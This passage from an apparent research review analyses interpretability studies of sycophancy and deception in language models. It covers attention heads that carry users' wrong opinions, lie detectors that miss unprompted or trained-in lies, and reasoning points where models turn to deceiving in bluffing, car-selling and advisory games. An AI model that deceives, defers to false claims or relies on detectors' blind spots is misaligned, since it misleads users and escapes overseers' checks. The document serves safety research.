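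The opinion heads seem to carry a reference to the user's choice more than the answer itself. Chen and colleagues took pairs of unrelated trivia questions, each with a wrong opinion from the user, and copied head outputs from one into the other. If a head carried the answer "Sydney", copying its output should make "Sydney" more probable even in a question about chemistry. The late heads had this effect, but the opinion heads had only about a fifth as much. A signal meaning "the option the user named" would behave this way, because it would refer to a different answer in the new prompt.

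The opinion heads also do more than copy a letter. When the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element", eight of the ten strongest early heads were the same as before. The overlap was also eight of ten when the questions had no answer options, and when the user named a wrong answer after the model had already given the right one.

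### Right opinions against wrong opinions

Pandey ran the "Am I correct?" pair on twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. He compared it with a second task, which he calls factual lying, although the model only has to judge whether a statement is true or false. For each task, he ranked heads by how much their output at the last token changed between the true and the false version. In Gemma-2-2B, the two tasks shared 13 of their top 15 heads. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40 to 87%, with a median of 67%.

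He then set the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. The model's agreement with wrong opinions rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false statements went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge, and that a sycophantic model registers the user's error but agrees anyway.

Disabling heads that produce agreement should make the model agree less, not more. These heads seem to carry a signal that the user is wrong, which helps the model disagree. Chen and colleagues also suspect that Pandey's contrast finds heads related to truthfulness rather than to the opinion. Another of Pandey's results fits this reading. He computed the average difference in activations between wrong and right opinions and called it the sycophancy direction, but removing it from the residual stream raised agreement in Gemma-2-27B from 10.5% to 100%.

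The evidence that the model detects the error even when it agrees is mixed. Gemma-2-2B rejected most wrong opinions, so an average over its activations mainly reflects cases where it resisted. Qwen3-8B is a better test because it agreed with every wrong opinion in the test set. A probe trained on its activations to tell right opinions from wrong ones also separated true statements from false ones, scoring 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The activations therefore contained information about the error even when the model agreed, but probe results alone don't show that the model used it.

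Disabling the shared heads in Qwen3-8B reduced agreement by 61 percentage points, the opposite of the effect in Gemma. This is hard to explain if the heads carry an error signal that the model fails to act on. Qwen's accuracy on statements stayed at 50%, which is no better than guessing on an even mix of true and false statements, so it can't show that knowledge survived. The Gemma result is also puzzling, because if the same heads detect errors in both tasks, disabling them should have hurt the true-or-false judgements. Gemma may have a second way to judge plain statements, in which case the shared heads are only part of its error detection.

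The ranking across twelve models measures how much each head's output changes, not what the change does. Pandey checked it by patching individual heads in three models with at most 8 billion parameters, since patching larger ones took too much computing time. The two tasks shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Chance alone would produce about 0.2 shared heads in Llama, so the tasks do share heads there, but far fewer than the headline figures suggest.

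Pandey also studied lying on instruction in seven models. One prompt told the model it was a dishonest assistant and should assert a particular wrong answer. The other told it to answer truthfully. Between 25% and 74% of the top heads were also top heads for wrong opinions. In Gemma-2-2B, he used path patching to trace connections between heads, and the effects of these connections correlated above 0.97 across wrong opinions, false statements and instructed lies. But the prompts for instructed lying differ in more than honesty, since only the dishonest one names a wrong answer. In all three contrasts, then, only one prompt contains a false answer, so some of the overlap may come from heads that respond to false answers, whether or not the model repeats them.

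That would also explain why the heads survive training against sycophancy, since a model needs to recognise false claims whether or not it goes along with them. Llama-3.3-70B is a retrained version of Llama-3.1-70B, and its rate of agreement was 3.5%, down from 39%. The two rankings still shared 51 of their top 72 heads, compared with 57 before the retraining.

### Pressure from several agents

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, replaced the single user with three other language models. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 humanities questions on which it assigned the right option a probability above 0.8. The prompt also contained arguments from a Gemma, a Qwen and a Mistral model, all defending the same wrong option. How often Llama changed its answer depended on how the pressure reached it:

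| Source of the wrong answer | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| One insistent user | 44.0% |
| Three unnamed arguments in the user's message | 35.8% |
| The same, plus a line saying that all three agree | 81.0% |
| Three named models in the user's message | 75.8% |
| The same arguments as the model's own earlier messages | 97.8% |
| The same arguments as output from a tool | 98.0% |

These prompts are much longer than the plain question and differ from it in many ways. Padding the insistent user's message to the length of the three-model version raised its effect only to 45.5%, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Both runs end with "The correct answer is (", which provides a matching position for patching.

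Kumarappan and Mujoo copied the residual stream from the plain run into the run with three named models. From layer 18 on, this reversed 96% of the drop in the probability of the right answer. A late patch should restore nearly everything, so the layer where recovery begins is more informative. Most of the change occurred between layers 14 and 18 and came through attention, while the MLPs contributed negligibly.

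That window may look narrower than it is because the score was a probability, which changes fastest when the two answers are about equally likely. If patching successive layers raised the logit difference between two answers evenly from −4 to 4, the middle half of those layers would account for almost 80% of the rise in probability.

Even so, the location agrees with the work on single users. In the same Llama model, Chen and colleagues found the opinion arriving from about layer 12 and the answer from layer 17, and Wang, Li and colleagues saw preferences separate at layers 16 to 19. Because the three studies used different prompts and scores, their agreement about depth is more convincing than if they had repeated the same experiment. It doesn't show whether the same heads are responsible.

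### A few heads or many

The findings seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues removed most sycophantic answers by patching four heads in an 8-billion-parameter model. Pandey patched all 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B together and restored only 13.1% of the gap between right and wrong opinions. Random heads restored 0.7%, so the effect is real, but Pandey's term for these heads, "causally sufficient", is strong for a 13% effect. When he replaced the heads' outputs with their averages, agreement rose by 3.5 points, which was indistinguishable from no change. In Mistral-7B, the shared heads passed both tests, with effects of 19.4% and 12.9%.

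The two results conflict partly because they use different scores. Suppose the logit difference between the right answer and the user's answer is 3 without the user's opinion in the prompt and −1 with it. A patch that raises the difference from −1 to 0.5 makes the model choose the right answer but closes only 1.5 / 4 = 37.5% of the gap. If every question were like this, the patch would cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 0. Chen and colleagues' 13.5% is based on counting answers, while Pandey's 13.1% is a share of the gap, so the two results could be much closer than they look.

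How important the heads appear also depends on how a researcher disables them. Replacing the outputs of the 51 shared heads in Llama-3.3-70B with averages gave no evidence that the heads were necessary. Setting them to zero shifted the logit difference by 4.60, compared with 0.17 for other heads with outputs of similar size, but zeroing can make a head look important for reasons unrelated to the user's opinion. The initial rate of agreement was also only 3.5%, so a reduction would have been hard to detect.

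Pandey disabled every attention head and then restored the top shared ones. In Phi-4, restoring just one of its 1,600 heads brought agreement to 41%. The intact model agreed only 1% of the time, so this head doesn't reproduce its behaviour, and the result doesn't show that the mechanism is extremely small. Without the other heads, the model can hardly combine the words of the question, so an answer that counts as agreement may have little to do with the user's opinion.

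*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) reports the most distributed result. The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B 948 social situations, such as a manager asking for approval of a misleading report. For each one, a system prompt told the model to play a character who was warm and keen on harmony, hungry for approval, afraid of conflict, or balanced and honest. They treat the first three characters as separate modes of sycophancy. The situations have no correct answer, so the researchers measured the KL divergence between next-token predictions before and after disabling parts of the model. Disabling the ten most important heads together had only 1.6 to 4.4% of the effect of zeroing a whole layer.

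Zeroing a layer disrupts grammar, vocabulary and everything else the layer handles, so most of the comparison effect probably has nothing to do with sycophancy. The comparison therefore doesn't show that more than 95% of the sycophancy lies elsewhere. The effect of changing the character is a more relevant yardstick. Near the end of the network, switching from the balanced character to an agreeable one changed the prediction by a divergence of 0.05 to 0.11, and disabling the ten heads changed it by 0.05 to 0.07. The two changes could be in different directions, so one is not a share of the other, but by this measure the heads' effect is substantial.

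The prediction they scored also covers only the start of the reply, as when a refusal is judged by its first word. In one of their situations, a doctor praises a patient who has private doubts about her treatment. The conflict-avoidant and balanced characters both begin with "That's". The balanced one mentions her questions about the treatment only later, so a score at the first token would miss this difference.

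Some of the disagreement comes from differences between models of similar size, not from the methods. Using the same kind of pair and the same score, Chen and colleagues needed four heads in Llama but ten or more in Mistral and Gemma to remove a similar proportion of sycophantic answers. It is less clear whether the behaviour is spread more widely in larger models, because the evidence from 70-billion-parameter models uses the right-against-wrong pair, which may trace error detection. Running Chen and colleagues' three prompts on a 70-billion-parameter model, and reporting the share of the gap as well as the number of changed answers, would help to separate the effect of size from the effect of the method.

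### What a factual question leaves out

Even for factual questions, it is unclear whether a model that switches to "B" in these experiments is deferring to the user or giving weight to any claim in its prompt. Several results suggest the second explanation. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiments, arguments presented as tool output had more influence than an insistent user. A single model arguing for the right answer reduced the rate of changed answers by 54 to 73 points, which might happen if the model being tested were weighing testimony.

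Sycophancy also doesn't seem to require training a model to please people. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared chat models with their base models, which had only learned to predict text. The base models changed their answers at least as often in 10 of 12 comparisons. Chen and colleagues gave the base version of Llama-3.1-8B a prompt containing "The answer is" followed by a wrong letter, without attributing it to a user. Seven of the base version's ten strongest early heads were also among the ten strongest in the chat version, though the chat version's top heads had more than twice the effect. Later training seems to have strengthened a response to stated answers that the model already had.

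Wang, Li and colleagues found that first-person opinions produced more agreement than the same opinions attributed to someone else, by 13.6 points on average. This suggests that a better pair of prompts for studying deference would give the same wrong answer in both, once as "I believe" and once as "They believe". Because both prompts would mention the wrong answer's letter, patching would trace only the effect of who holds the opinion. Wang, Li and colleagues compared the activations for such prompts, but they patched prompts with and without an opinion.

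Chen and colleagues also tested pushback that doesn't name another answer, by having the user reject a correct answer and ask "Are you sure?" In Llama, only four of the ten strongest early heads were the same as when the user proposed a specific answer. The researchers could decode the model's original answer from several of the others using probes, so they suggested that these heads suppress it, but this still needs a direct test. The other models provided less data. Gemma-2-9B changed its answer so rarely that only 12 usable questions remained.

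Matters of opinion have no correct token. Pandey tested agreement and disagreement with contested claims, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza. In five models, the heads with the largest changes overlapped with those for wrong factual opinions and false statements far more than chance would predict. But the direction they wrote into the residual stream was almost unrelated to the one for factual correctness, with an absolute cosine below 0.14 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). Between wrong factual opinions and false statements, the average cosine for the top heads was 0.43 to 0.81, depending on the model.

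Head-level results can mislead because patching a head replaces its whole output, so the same head can rank highly for two tasks while carrying unrelated information in each. A researcher who saw only that the tasks share heads might expect an intervention against factual sycophancy to work on matters of taste. When Pandey disabled the heads shared by all three tasks, agreement with contested claims fell by 6.5 points in Llama-3.3-70B, but in Gemma-2-2B the logits shifted slightly towards agreement.

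The unrelated directions don't prove that models have separate mechanisms for agreeing about facts and agreeing about tastes, because one tendency to defer could produce both. Pandey's factual pair varies whether the user is right, so that tendency would largely cancel out of it. Contested claims can't be varied this way, so adding and removing the user's opinion in both settings would be a fairer comparison.

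Jain and colleagues argue that sycophancy is more than one behaviour. A judge model that saw only the replies identified which character the model had been prompted to play 57.8% of the time, while a simple classifier identified it perfectly from the activations. Each character had its own fixed system prompt, so the classifier may partly have recognised the prompt's wording. They repeated the test without character prompts, using situations designed to create each kind of pressure, and the classifier was still 96.7% accurate. They acknowledge that it may have relied on regularities in how the situations were written. The results show that the model represents these prompts differently, but they don't establish that it agrees for different reasons.

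To study flattery and soft feedback, a researcher could make the model judge a poem in one word and compare a prompt in which the user wrote the poem with one in which a stranger did. This gives a matched pair of prompts and two tokens to compare, such as "good" and "weak", but it doesn't show which verdict is honest, since the model might be too kind to the user or too harsh on the stranger. The one-word limit would also miss a common form of soft feedback, in which the model mentions the poem's faults but buries them under praise.

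## Deception, studied by branching from a shared line of reasoning

Researchers can study lying in much the same way as factual sycophancy, by asking a question with a known answer and telling the model to get it wrong. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) gave Llama-2-70b-chat simple true or false statements under two system prompts, one asking for honesty and one describing the model as a deceitful AI that always gives the wrong answer. The researchers also wrote the start of the model's reply, ending in words such as "The statement is definitely", so that the next token would be "True" or "False". Without that opening, the model told to lie wrote filler words before "True" more often than before "False", which distorted the score.

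The model's accuracy on scientific facts was 96.2% under the honest prompt and 4.4% under the lying prompt. The system prompts differ in length, so Campbell and colleagues patched only the last 25 positions. Copying the outputs of 46 heads, 0.9% of the total, from the honest run into the lying run raised accuracy to 83.0%. The reverse patch lowered accuracy under the honest prompt to 19.5%.

But the two runs differ in their instructions, and a model can follow an instruction to answer falsely without misleading anyone. Another of their lying prompts asked for "True" when a statement is false and "False" when it is true, so whoever wrote the prompt knows how to read the answers. Patching between such prompts may find heads that reverse an answer on request, and these may have no role when a model deceives on its own. The same doubt applies to the heads that Pandey found for both instructed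 lies and agreement with wrong opinions.

### Deception without an instruction

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B. Some prompts told the model to make up or leave out a fact, and others only gave it a reason to. For each set of prompts, Luikham computed a direction, the average difference in activations between deceptive and honest responses. Over the tokens of the response, at layer 35, the two directions had a cosine of 0.52 for made-up facts and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 by chance. At the last token of the prompt, the cosines were only 0.05 and 0.01.

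A probe trained on unprompted deception was 93% accurate when it read the response, but only 53% accurate at the last token of the prompt, where guessing gives 50%. One explanation is that unprompted deception is determined only as the model writes, whereas an instruction to lie determines it before the answer begins. If so, patching at the end of the prompt would be too early for unprompted deception. However, directions computed at that position were the most effective for steering. Subtracting the direction for unprompted omission lowered a judge model's omission score from 49.7 to 14.0 out of 100.

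Several tests of lie detectors suggest that researchers shouldn't assume all lies share a mechanism, so results from studying prompted lies may not apply to the rest. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector scored 0.90 to 1.00 on prompted deception but 0.53 to 0.72 on unprompted deception, where 0.5 is chance. It flagged only 9% of the unprompted lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter one, though the paper describes the missed lies as subtle.

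In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models to recognise half of the types of lie they studied. The detectors scored 0.95 on those types and 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. Surface similarity between two settings predicted transfer better than the type of lie did. According to the paper, Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) also found that detectors fail to generalise across types of lie, using an earlier set of tests called Liars' Bench.

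Lies that a model learns in training are even harder to detect. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to hide a belief, such as that the user is female. Three detectors that use activations or token probabilities had a median accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but 0.50 to 0.65 on these models. Two of the three also did badly when a prompt produced the same hidden belief, so training wasn't the only cause.

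These results don't prove that each kind of lie has its own mechanism, because a detector can also fail by learning the wrong cues. Luikham's probes transferred fairly well when they only had to separate honest from deceptive responses. But when they also had to classify the type of deception, those trained on instructed lies recognised only 16% of unprompted fabrications. A researcher who wants to explain unprompted deception therefore needs examples of it.

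### Incentives and labels

An incentive is the obvious alternative to an instruction. A model playing a financial adviser might see a commission of $3,500 on a bad product in one prompt and $0 in the other. The prompts would be nearly identical, but the larger commission also changes every comparison between the products, so patching might find heads that handle amounts of money. The incentive may also fail to change the model's behaviour. In Luikham's experiment, prompts meant to encourage made-up facts produced an average fabrication score of only 6.2 out of 100.

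Deception is also hard to score, because the same words can be honest or deceptive. "I have another offer for $340,000" is deceptive only if the speaker has no such offer. No pair of answer tokens can represent honesty and deception here, and even a judge who reads the whole response needs to know whether the offer exists.

Knowing the facts may not be enough either. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They compare simpler cases to a dog that whines at the door when it wants to play. The dog may only have learned that whining gets the door opened, with no idea what its owner will believe. They also point out that a model may be playing a character, or a prompt may have changed what it believes. Labelling is also difficult in practice.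 When Hopkins and colleagues had a judge model check their labels against the full information about each case, roughly 25% of the labels changed.

### Resampling a line of reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, so a researcher can search it for the point where the outcome changes. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed this method on mathematics problems. They cut the reasoning off just after a given sentence and had the model finish it 100 times, then did the same from just before that sentence. If the two sets of answers differ, the sentence affects the outcome.

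An older approach cuts the reasoning off and forces an immediate answer, which can mislead. For example, one of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Five digits at four bits each suggests 20, but the answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three bits. Suppose a model plans to check its work and notices the three-bit digit near the end. If forced to answer right after making the plan, it would still answer 20, and the plan would seem to have had no effect. Letting the model finish reveals the effect.

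When a sentence is resampled, the model may write nearly the same sentence again, so Bogdan and colleagues kept only the continuations in which the replacement had a different meaning. Across 20 reasoning texts from one model, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt had larger effects than those that carried out calculations, whereas forced answers had suggested that the calculations mattered more.

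### Five situations with automatic labels

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, applied resampling to deception. They built five situations in which the model knows something that the other party doesn't and can gain by misleading them. A program assigns the label from the state of the game and the action that the model chooses:

| Situation | What only the model knows | What counts as deceptive |
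|---|---|---|
| Card game (Bluff) | Which cards it plays face down | At least one card doesn't match the rank it claims |
| Maze guide, paid per instruction | The full map | Recommending a direction that is not on a shortest path |
| Investment adviser | Returns, volatility and commissions | Recommending the product with the highest commission, the lowest return and the highest volatility |
| Used-car seller | The car's defects | Choosing to conceal a defect instead of disclosing it |
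| Job candidate | Whether it has a better offer | Claiming a higher competing offer |

These labels are consistent and easy to assign to millions of continuations. But they describe only what the model does, not what it intends. An adviser who recommends the bad product while openly explaining its risks still counts as deceptive. So does a maze guide who makes a mistake, though mistakes should be less common because the prompt lists the shortest directions.

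Merrill and Srivastava emphasise that they never prompt for deception, but their prompts come close. They give the maze guide the goal of keeping the other player in the maze, and they give the car seller and the job candidate short lists of actions that include the deceptive one. Bluffing is also part of the card game. The model chooses for itself in all five situations, which is better than directly ordering it to lie, but it may still be playing a role.

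### Finding the sentence where deception becomes likely

They studied four reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B and three smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. For each starting state, they sampled responses until they had one honest and one deceptive example. They then worked through the reasoning in each example, keeping the text up to the end of a sentence, sampling 50 continuations from that point and counting how many ended in deception.

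Suppose 10 of 50 continuations are deceptive after sentence 21 and 41 of 50 after sentence 22. The rate rises from 0.20 to 0.82, so sentence 22 seems to have decided the outcome. Merrill and Srivastava call a sentence a commitment juncture if it changes the rate by more than 0.3 in either direction. In one of their examples from the investment situation, the model weighs the investor's interests against the commission, then concludes that "the advisor should recommend Option 2".

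The threshold of 0.3 allows for sampling error. With 50 continuations, the standard error of a rate is largest when the true rate is 0.5:

standard error of one rate = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.071

A jump is the difference between two such rates, so their errors combine:

standard error of the jump = √(0.071² + 0.071²) ≈ 0.10

A jump of 0.3 is therefore about three standard errors. If the true rate stayed at 0.5, sampling error would produce an upward jump this large about once in a thousand comparisons.

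The reasoning texts average 43 to 70 sentences, depending on the model, and testing every sentence would take too much computing time. Merrill and Srivastava first used a binary search to find roughly where the rate passes 0.5. They then repeatedly tested the midpoint of whichever interval contained the largest rise. This took 14 or 15 tests per text, though it could miss a second turning point in a stretch the search skipped. Even with fewer tests, the project generated 91.5 billion tokens and ran for about six weeks on 24 GPUs.

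Many texts had no juncture:

| Model | Deceptive texts with a sharp turn to deception | Honest texts with a sharp turn to honesty |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 36.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 71.0% |

Part of the explanation is how the method defines a jump. The rate before a sentence already averages over everything the model might write next. If the model has an 80% chance of writing a sentence that makes deception certain, and all the alternatives lead to honesty, the rate before that sentence is 0.8. Writing the sentence raises the rate by only 0.2, which is below the threshold, even though it settles the outcome. Bogdan and colleagues' filter for similar sentences would correct for this, but Merrill and Srivastava don't use it here. The method therefore finds a turn to deception only where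 the model still had a substantial chance of being honest.

This may be why GPT-OSS-20B has so few deceptive junctures. Most of its honest texts contain a sharp turn to honesty, which suggests that it often starts out likely to deceive. The rate of deception may also change too gradually to produce a juncture. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, no single step reaches the threshold. In some combinations of model and situation, only about 2% of deceptive texts had a juncture. With 14 comparisons per text, sampling error alone could, in the worst case, account for more than half of those junctures.

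Human readers mostly recognised the junctures that the method did find. Merrill and Srivastava showed them excerpts from texts that ended in deception. The majority prediction was deception for 26.1% of excerpts that stopped just before the juncture, and for 78.7% when the next sentence was included. In a second test, readers looked for the first sentence where the decision became clear. In about a third of responses they found none, but where readers chose a sentence, their majority choice matched the method's 96.8% of the time.

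The junctures also share something across situations. Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers to recognise deceptive junctures in four situations and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers using only words scored at most 0.544, while those using attention patterns scored 0.641 to 0.729. But attention patterns predicted turns to honesty about equally well, so they may reflect decision-making more than deception.

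### Two continuations as the pair

A juncture gives two matched runs without a corrupted prompt. Both runs share the prompt and all the reasoning before the juncture. One then continues with the deceptive sentence, and the other with a sentence from a continuation that ended honestly. Such a continuation should be available, because the deception rate must have been below 0.7 before the juncture to rise by more than 0.3.

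This resembles pairing a refusing and a complying opening to the same request, except that the model wrote both continuations itself. The two runs are identical up to the branch, so the model samples both sentences from the same probabilities, and chance determines which one it writes. As with the paired openings, patching can therefore show which heads help continue the deceptive sentence once it has begun, but not what earlier in the reasoning made deception likely.

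Merrill and Srivastava compute the score by teacher forcing on the deceptive sentence. They average the log-probabilities of its tokens and measure how far the average falls when they patch in activations from the honest run. They report this as the percentage fall in the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A 50% fall means that each token is half as probable on average, so a ten-token sentence becomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less probable.

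Averaging keeps long sentences from dominating the results. But the patch can't affect the first token of the sentence, because the model predicts it from the last position of the shared text. If that token already separates honesty from deception, the score misses that choice.

The two sentences usually differ in length as well as wording. If the honest one is too short, Merrill and Srivastava add sentences from the honest continuation until there are enough tokens. They then copy the activations into the deceptive sentence token by token, starting from the first position. As with the reward models' pairs of responses, this matches the positions but not the words, so a patch brings in differences in grammar and meaning along with any difference in honesty.

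### What patching did to the deceptive sentence

Merrill and Srivastava ranked heads by attribution patching on the card game, summing the estimated effects over all positions in the sentence. They tried the top 1, 2, 4, 8 heads and so on, and kept the smallest group that cut the average token probability by at least 50% on a validation set. They then tested the same heads on new card games and on the other situations.

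A patch can lower the probability of one exact sentence just by disrupting the model, and this score has no second answer that would reveal the damage, so controls are essential. One control patches random heads, sometimes from the same layers as the selected heads. Another patches the selected heads with activations from unrelated deceptive sentences. If the selected heads respond specifically to honesty, patching in activations from the honest continuation should have a larger effect than either control.

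The table gives the fall in average token probability when they patched the selected heads:

| Model | Heads selected | Card game, honest source | Card game, unrelated deceptive source | Other situations, honest source | Other situations, unrelated deceptive source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 (4.1%) | 57.6% | 32.5% | 52.8% | 18.7% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 (3.3%) | 53.2% | 34.3% | 48.2% | 20.6% |
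| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 (0.8%) | 45.5% | 34.2% | 30.7% | 21.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 75.4% | 67.1% | 77.3% | 69.1% |

Random heads reduced the probability by less than 14% in the three smaller models and by 25 to 31% in GPT-OSS-20B, so the choice of heads clearly matters. The same choice carries over from a card game to selling cars and negotiating pay, which is the best evidence in the study that these heads do something general.

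It is less clear that the heads have to do with honesty. The honest source always had the larger effect, but unrelated deceptive sentences had a considerable one too. In the card game, the fall in log-probability they caused was 46% of the honest source's in Qwen-7B and 79% in GPT-OSS-20B. Much of the result therefore seems to come from replacing the heads' outputs with ones that don't fit the sentence.

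Another control added the average difference between deceptive and honest activations, which should push the model towards deception and leave a deceptive sentence at least as probable as before. This had little effect in the smaller models, but in GPT-OSS-20B it cut the average token probability by 50.6% outside the card game, so that model's heads seem sensitive to many kinds of disturbance.

The remaining difference between honest and deceptive sources could also reflect the particular action each recommends. In the maze, the honest continuation might recommend "LEFT" while the deceptive one recommends "RIGHT". Activations from the honest run would then make "RIGHT" less probable even if the heads carried only the direction. To test this, a researcher could patch from a second deceptive continuation of the same reasoning, one that recommends a different wrong turn. If this had as large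 an effect as patching from the honest continuation, the heads would probably be carrying the choice of action. A much smaller effect would strengthen the case for a link with honesty.

### From one sentence to the outcome

Making a deceptive sentence less probable doesn't necessarily make the model less deceptive, because it can deceive in other words. Suppose 60% of continuations are deceptive and one particular deceptive sentence begins 1 in 1,000 continuations. Removing that sentence would lower the rate of deception by at most 0.1 percentage points. The patched model might also avoid deception in one sentence and then deceive in the next.

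Merrill and Srivastava tested the outcome separately by steering Qwen-7B. They used card-game sentences to compute the average difference between honest and deceptive activations in the 32 selected heads. In each situation, they started from ten points where the model was about to turn to deception and added twice that difference while it wrote the next 50 tokens. They then let the model finish and labelled the action it chose. Deception fell in all five situations, from 63.0% to 51.9% on average.

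The outcome changed, but by much less than the patching results might suggest. Merrill and Srivastava regard the reduction as a lower bound, since they steered only briefly and the model could return to deception afterwards. Longer steering might reduce deception further, though it might also disrupt the reasoning. The result comes from one model, the one whose deceptive texts most often contained a juncture, and from points chosen because deception was likely there.

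Resampling could connect the patching results to the outcome more directly. A researcher could leave the deceptive sentence in place, patch in the selected heads from the honest continuation, and then sample 50 endings. If deception became much rarer, those heads would affect the model's later choice as well as its wording. The reverse patch, from the deceptive continuation into the honest one, would test whether the heads are enough to cause deception.

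## An unacknowledged suggestion, traced through a fixed response

A user's opinion can also sway a model on a question with no agreed answer, and the model's written reasoning may never mention that opinion. Im, Oldfield and colleagues studied this in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), using moral dilemmas from *Scruples* (2020), a collection of about 32,000 stories that people posted on Reddit to ask whether they had behaved badly. Other Reddit users gave a median of eight verdicts per story.

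Each story appears in two prompts, which both end by asking whether the author is in the wrong. One of them adds a sentence just before the question: "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." Im and colleagues compared the models' answers with the community's verdicts, then looked for mentions of the suggestion in 500 responses from each model:

| Model | Accuracy without the suggestion | Accuracy with it | Responses that mention it |
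|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 76.2% | 72.6% | At least 4 of 500 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 72.3% | 62.5% | At least 113 of 500 |

The fall in accuracy probably understates the suggestion's influence. The sentence is the same for every story, so for some stories it agrees with the community. If it turned 14% of answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by only 10 points although 18% of the answers had changed. The counts of mentions are minimums, because Im and colleagues searched for words such as "user" and "suggested" and read only the matches. The counts also cover all responses to the suggestion, including those it didn't affect.

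In the studies of sycophancy on factual questions, the answer came immediately after the prompt, so researchers could compare two answer letters at that position. These models reason at length before answering, and the suggestion could affect them at any point in that reasoning.

### Comparing predictions on the same text

Two sampled responses rarely share their wording, even when they answer the same prompt, so their activations at a given position may belong to unrelated words, as with the reward models' pairs of responses. Resampling continuations could show where in the reasoning the verdict changes, but not which activations carry the suggestion at that point.

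Im and colleagues therefore compare the model's predictions on one fixed text:

1. Let the model write a response to each prompt.
2. Take one of these responses and feed it through the model twice, once after each prompt.
3. At every position in the response, measure the KL divergence between the two predictions for the next token.
4. Train a small network, the edit module, to change the activations in one run so that its predictions match those in the other.

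They do this with both responses and in both directions, adding the suggestion's effect to one run and removing it from the other. Steering attribution patching also held the response fixed, but it compared only two tokens at each position. Here the comparison covers the 64 most probable tokens from each run, plus the token that comes next in the response. At 90% of positions, these tokens account for at least about 99.3% of the probability.

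The edit module works near the middle of the model, after layer 20 in Gemma and layer 17 in DeepSeek. At every position in the prompt and response, it computes a vector from the residual stream at that position and adds it there. The later layers then run as usual.

The module never copies an activation from the other run. Its training signal comes only from predictions on the response, which has the same tokens in both runs. The prompts therefore don't have to align, and the second could be longer, shorter or completely reworded.

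This experiment hardly needed that freedom. The two runs share the same text before the suggestion and the same question and response after it, so a researcher could count positions from the end of the prompt and copy activations across directly, as Im and colleagues do later. The module would be more useful for paraphrased prompts, which they haven't tested.

### A score without answer tokens

The measure of success is the share of the original divergence that an edit removes:

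recovery = 1 − (remaining divergence / original divergence)

Suppose a response has four tokens, and the divergences between the two prompts' predictions for them are 0.02, 0.30, 0.04 and 0.04, which average 0.10. After the edit, the divergences from the target are 0.02, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.06, which average 0.06. Recovery is 1 − 0.06 / 0.10 = 40%, even though the prediction for the last token got worse. A perfect match would give 100%, and a negative value means the edit moved the predictions further from the target on average.

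Recovery replaces the normalised logit difference as the score. In DeepSeek, the module recovered 47.8% of the divergence. Im and colleagues also trained a version to reproduce the other run's activations instead of its predictions. That version matched the activations more closely but recovered only 20.4% of the divergence, and in Gemma its recovery was negative.

Part of this gap comes from the design of the comparison. Im and colleagues trained the first module on the same quantity they used to score both. They also let it edit every position, while the second edited only the question and the response. The second module also had a harder problem, because later attention heads can read the tokens of the suggestion directly. Even a perfect copy of the activations at the question and the response would not remove those tokens from the prompt or add them to it. A module trained on predictions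 can compensate for this.

Gemma's negative result shows that an edit can bring activations closer to the right values while making the predictions worse, so similarity between activations is a poor test of whether an intervention reproduces a behaviour.

### Which edits matter

Im and colleagues used integrated gradients to divide the recovery among positions, with 16 steps between no edit and the full edit. They checked the scores by removing one edit at a time, leaving the others in place, and measuring how much the divergence rose. In each response they tested the five edits with the largest scores and five random ones. The median rank correlation between an edit's score and the effect of removing it was 0.58 in Gemma and 0.68 in DeepSeek. Using the edit's size instead of its score gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53.

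Including the five largest scores makes a high correlation more likely. When Im and colleagues tested every token in ten responses, the correlation was lower, which they attribute to noise among the many edits with scores near zero. The scores seem good enough to find the strongest edits, but not to rank the rest.

Many of the strongest edits fell on words in the question or on what Im and colleagues call filler tokens, such as spaces, line breaks and punctuation. For each response, they took the 5% of tokens with the largest scores, then listed the ten kinds of token that appeared there most often. The table shows how often some of these tokens were in the top 5% when they occurred:

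| Token | Gemma | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| "wrong" | 29.5% | 34.1% |
| "author" | 13.5% | 22.8% |
| Four-space indent | 29.5% | Not in the list |
| Blank line | 23.1% | Not in the list |
| Full stop | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Comma | Not in the list | 4.3% |

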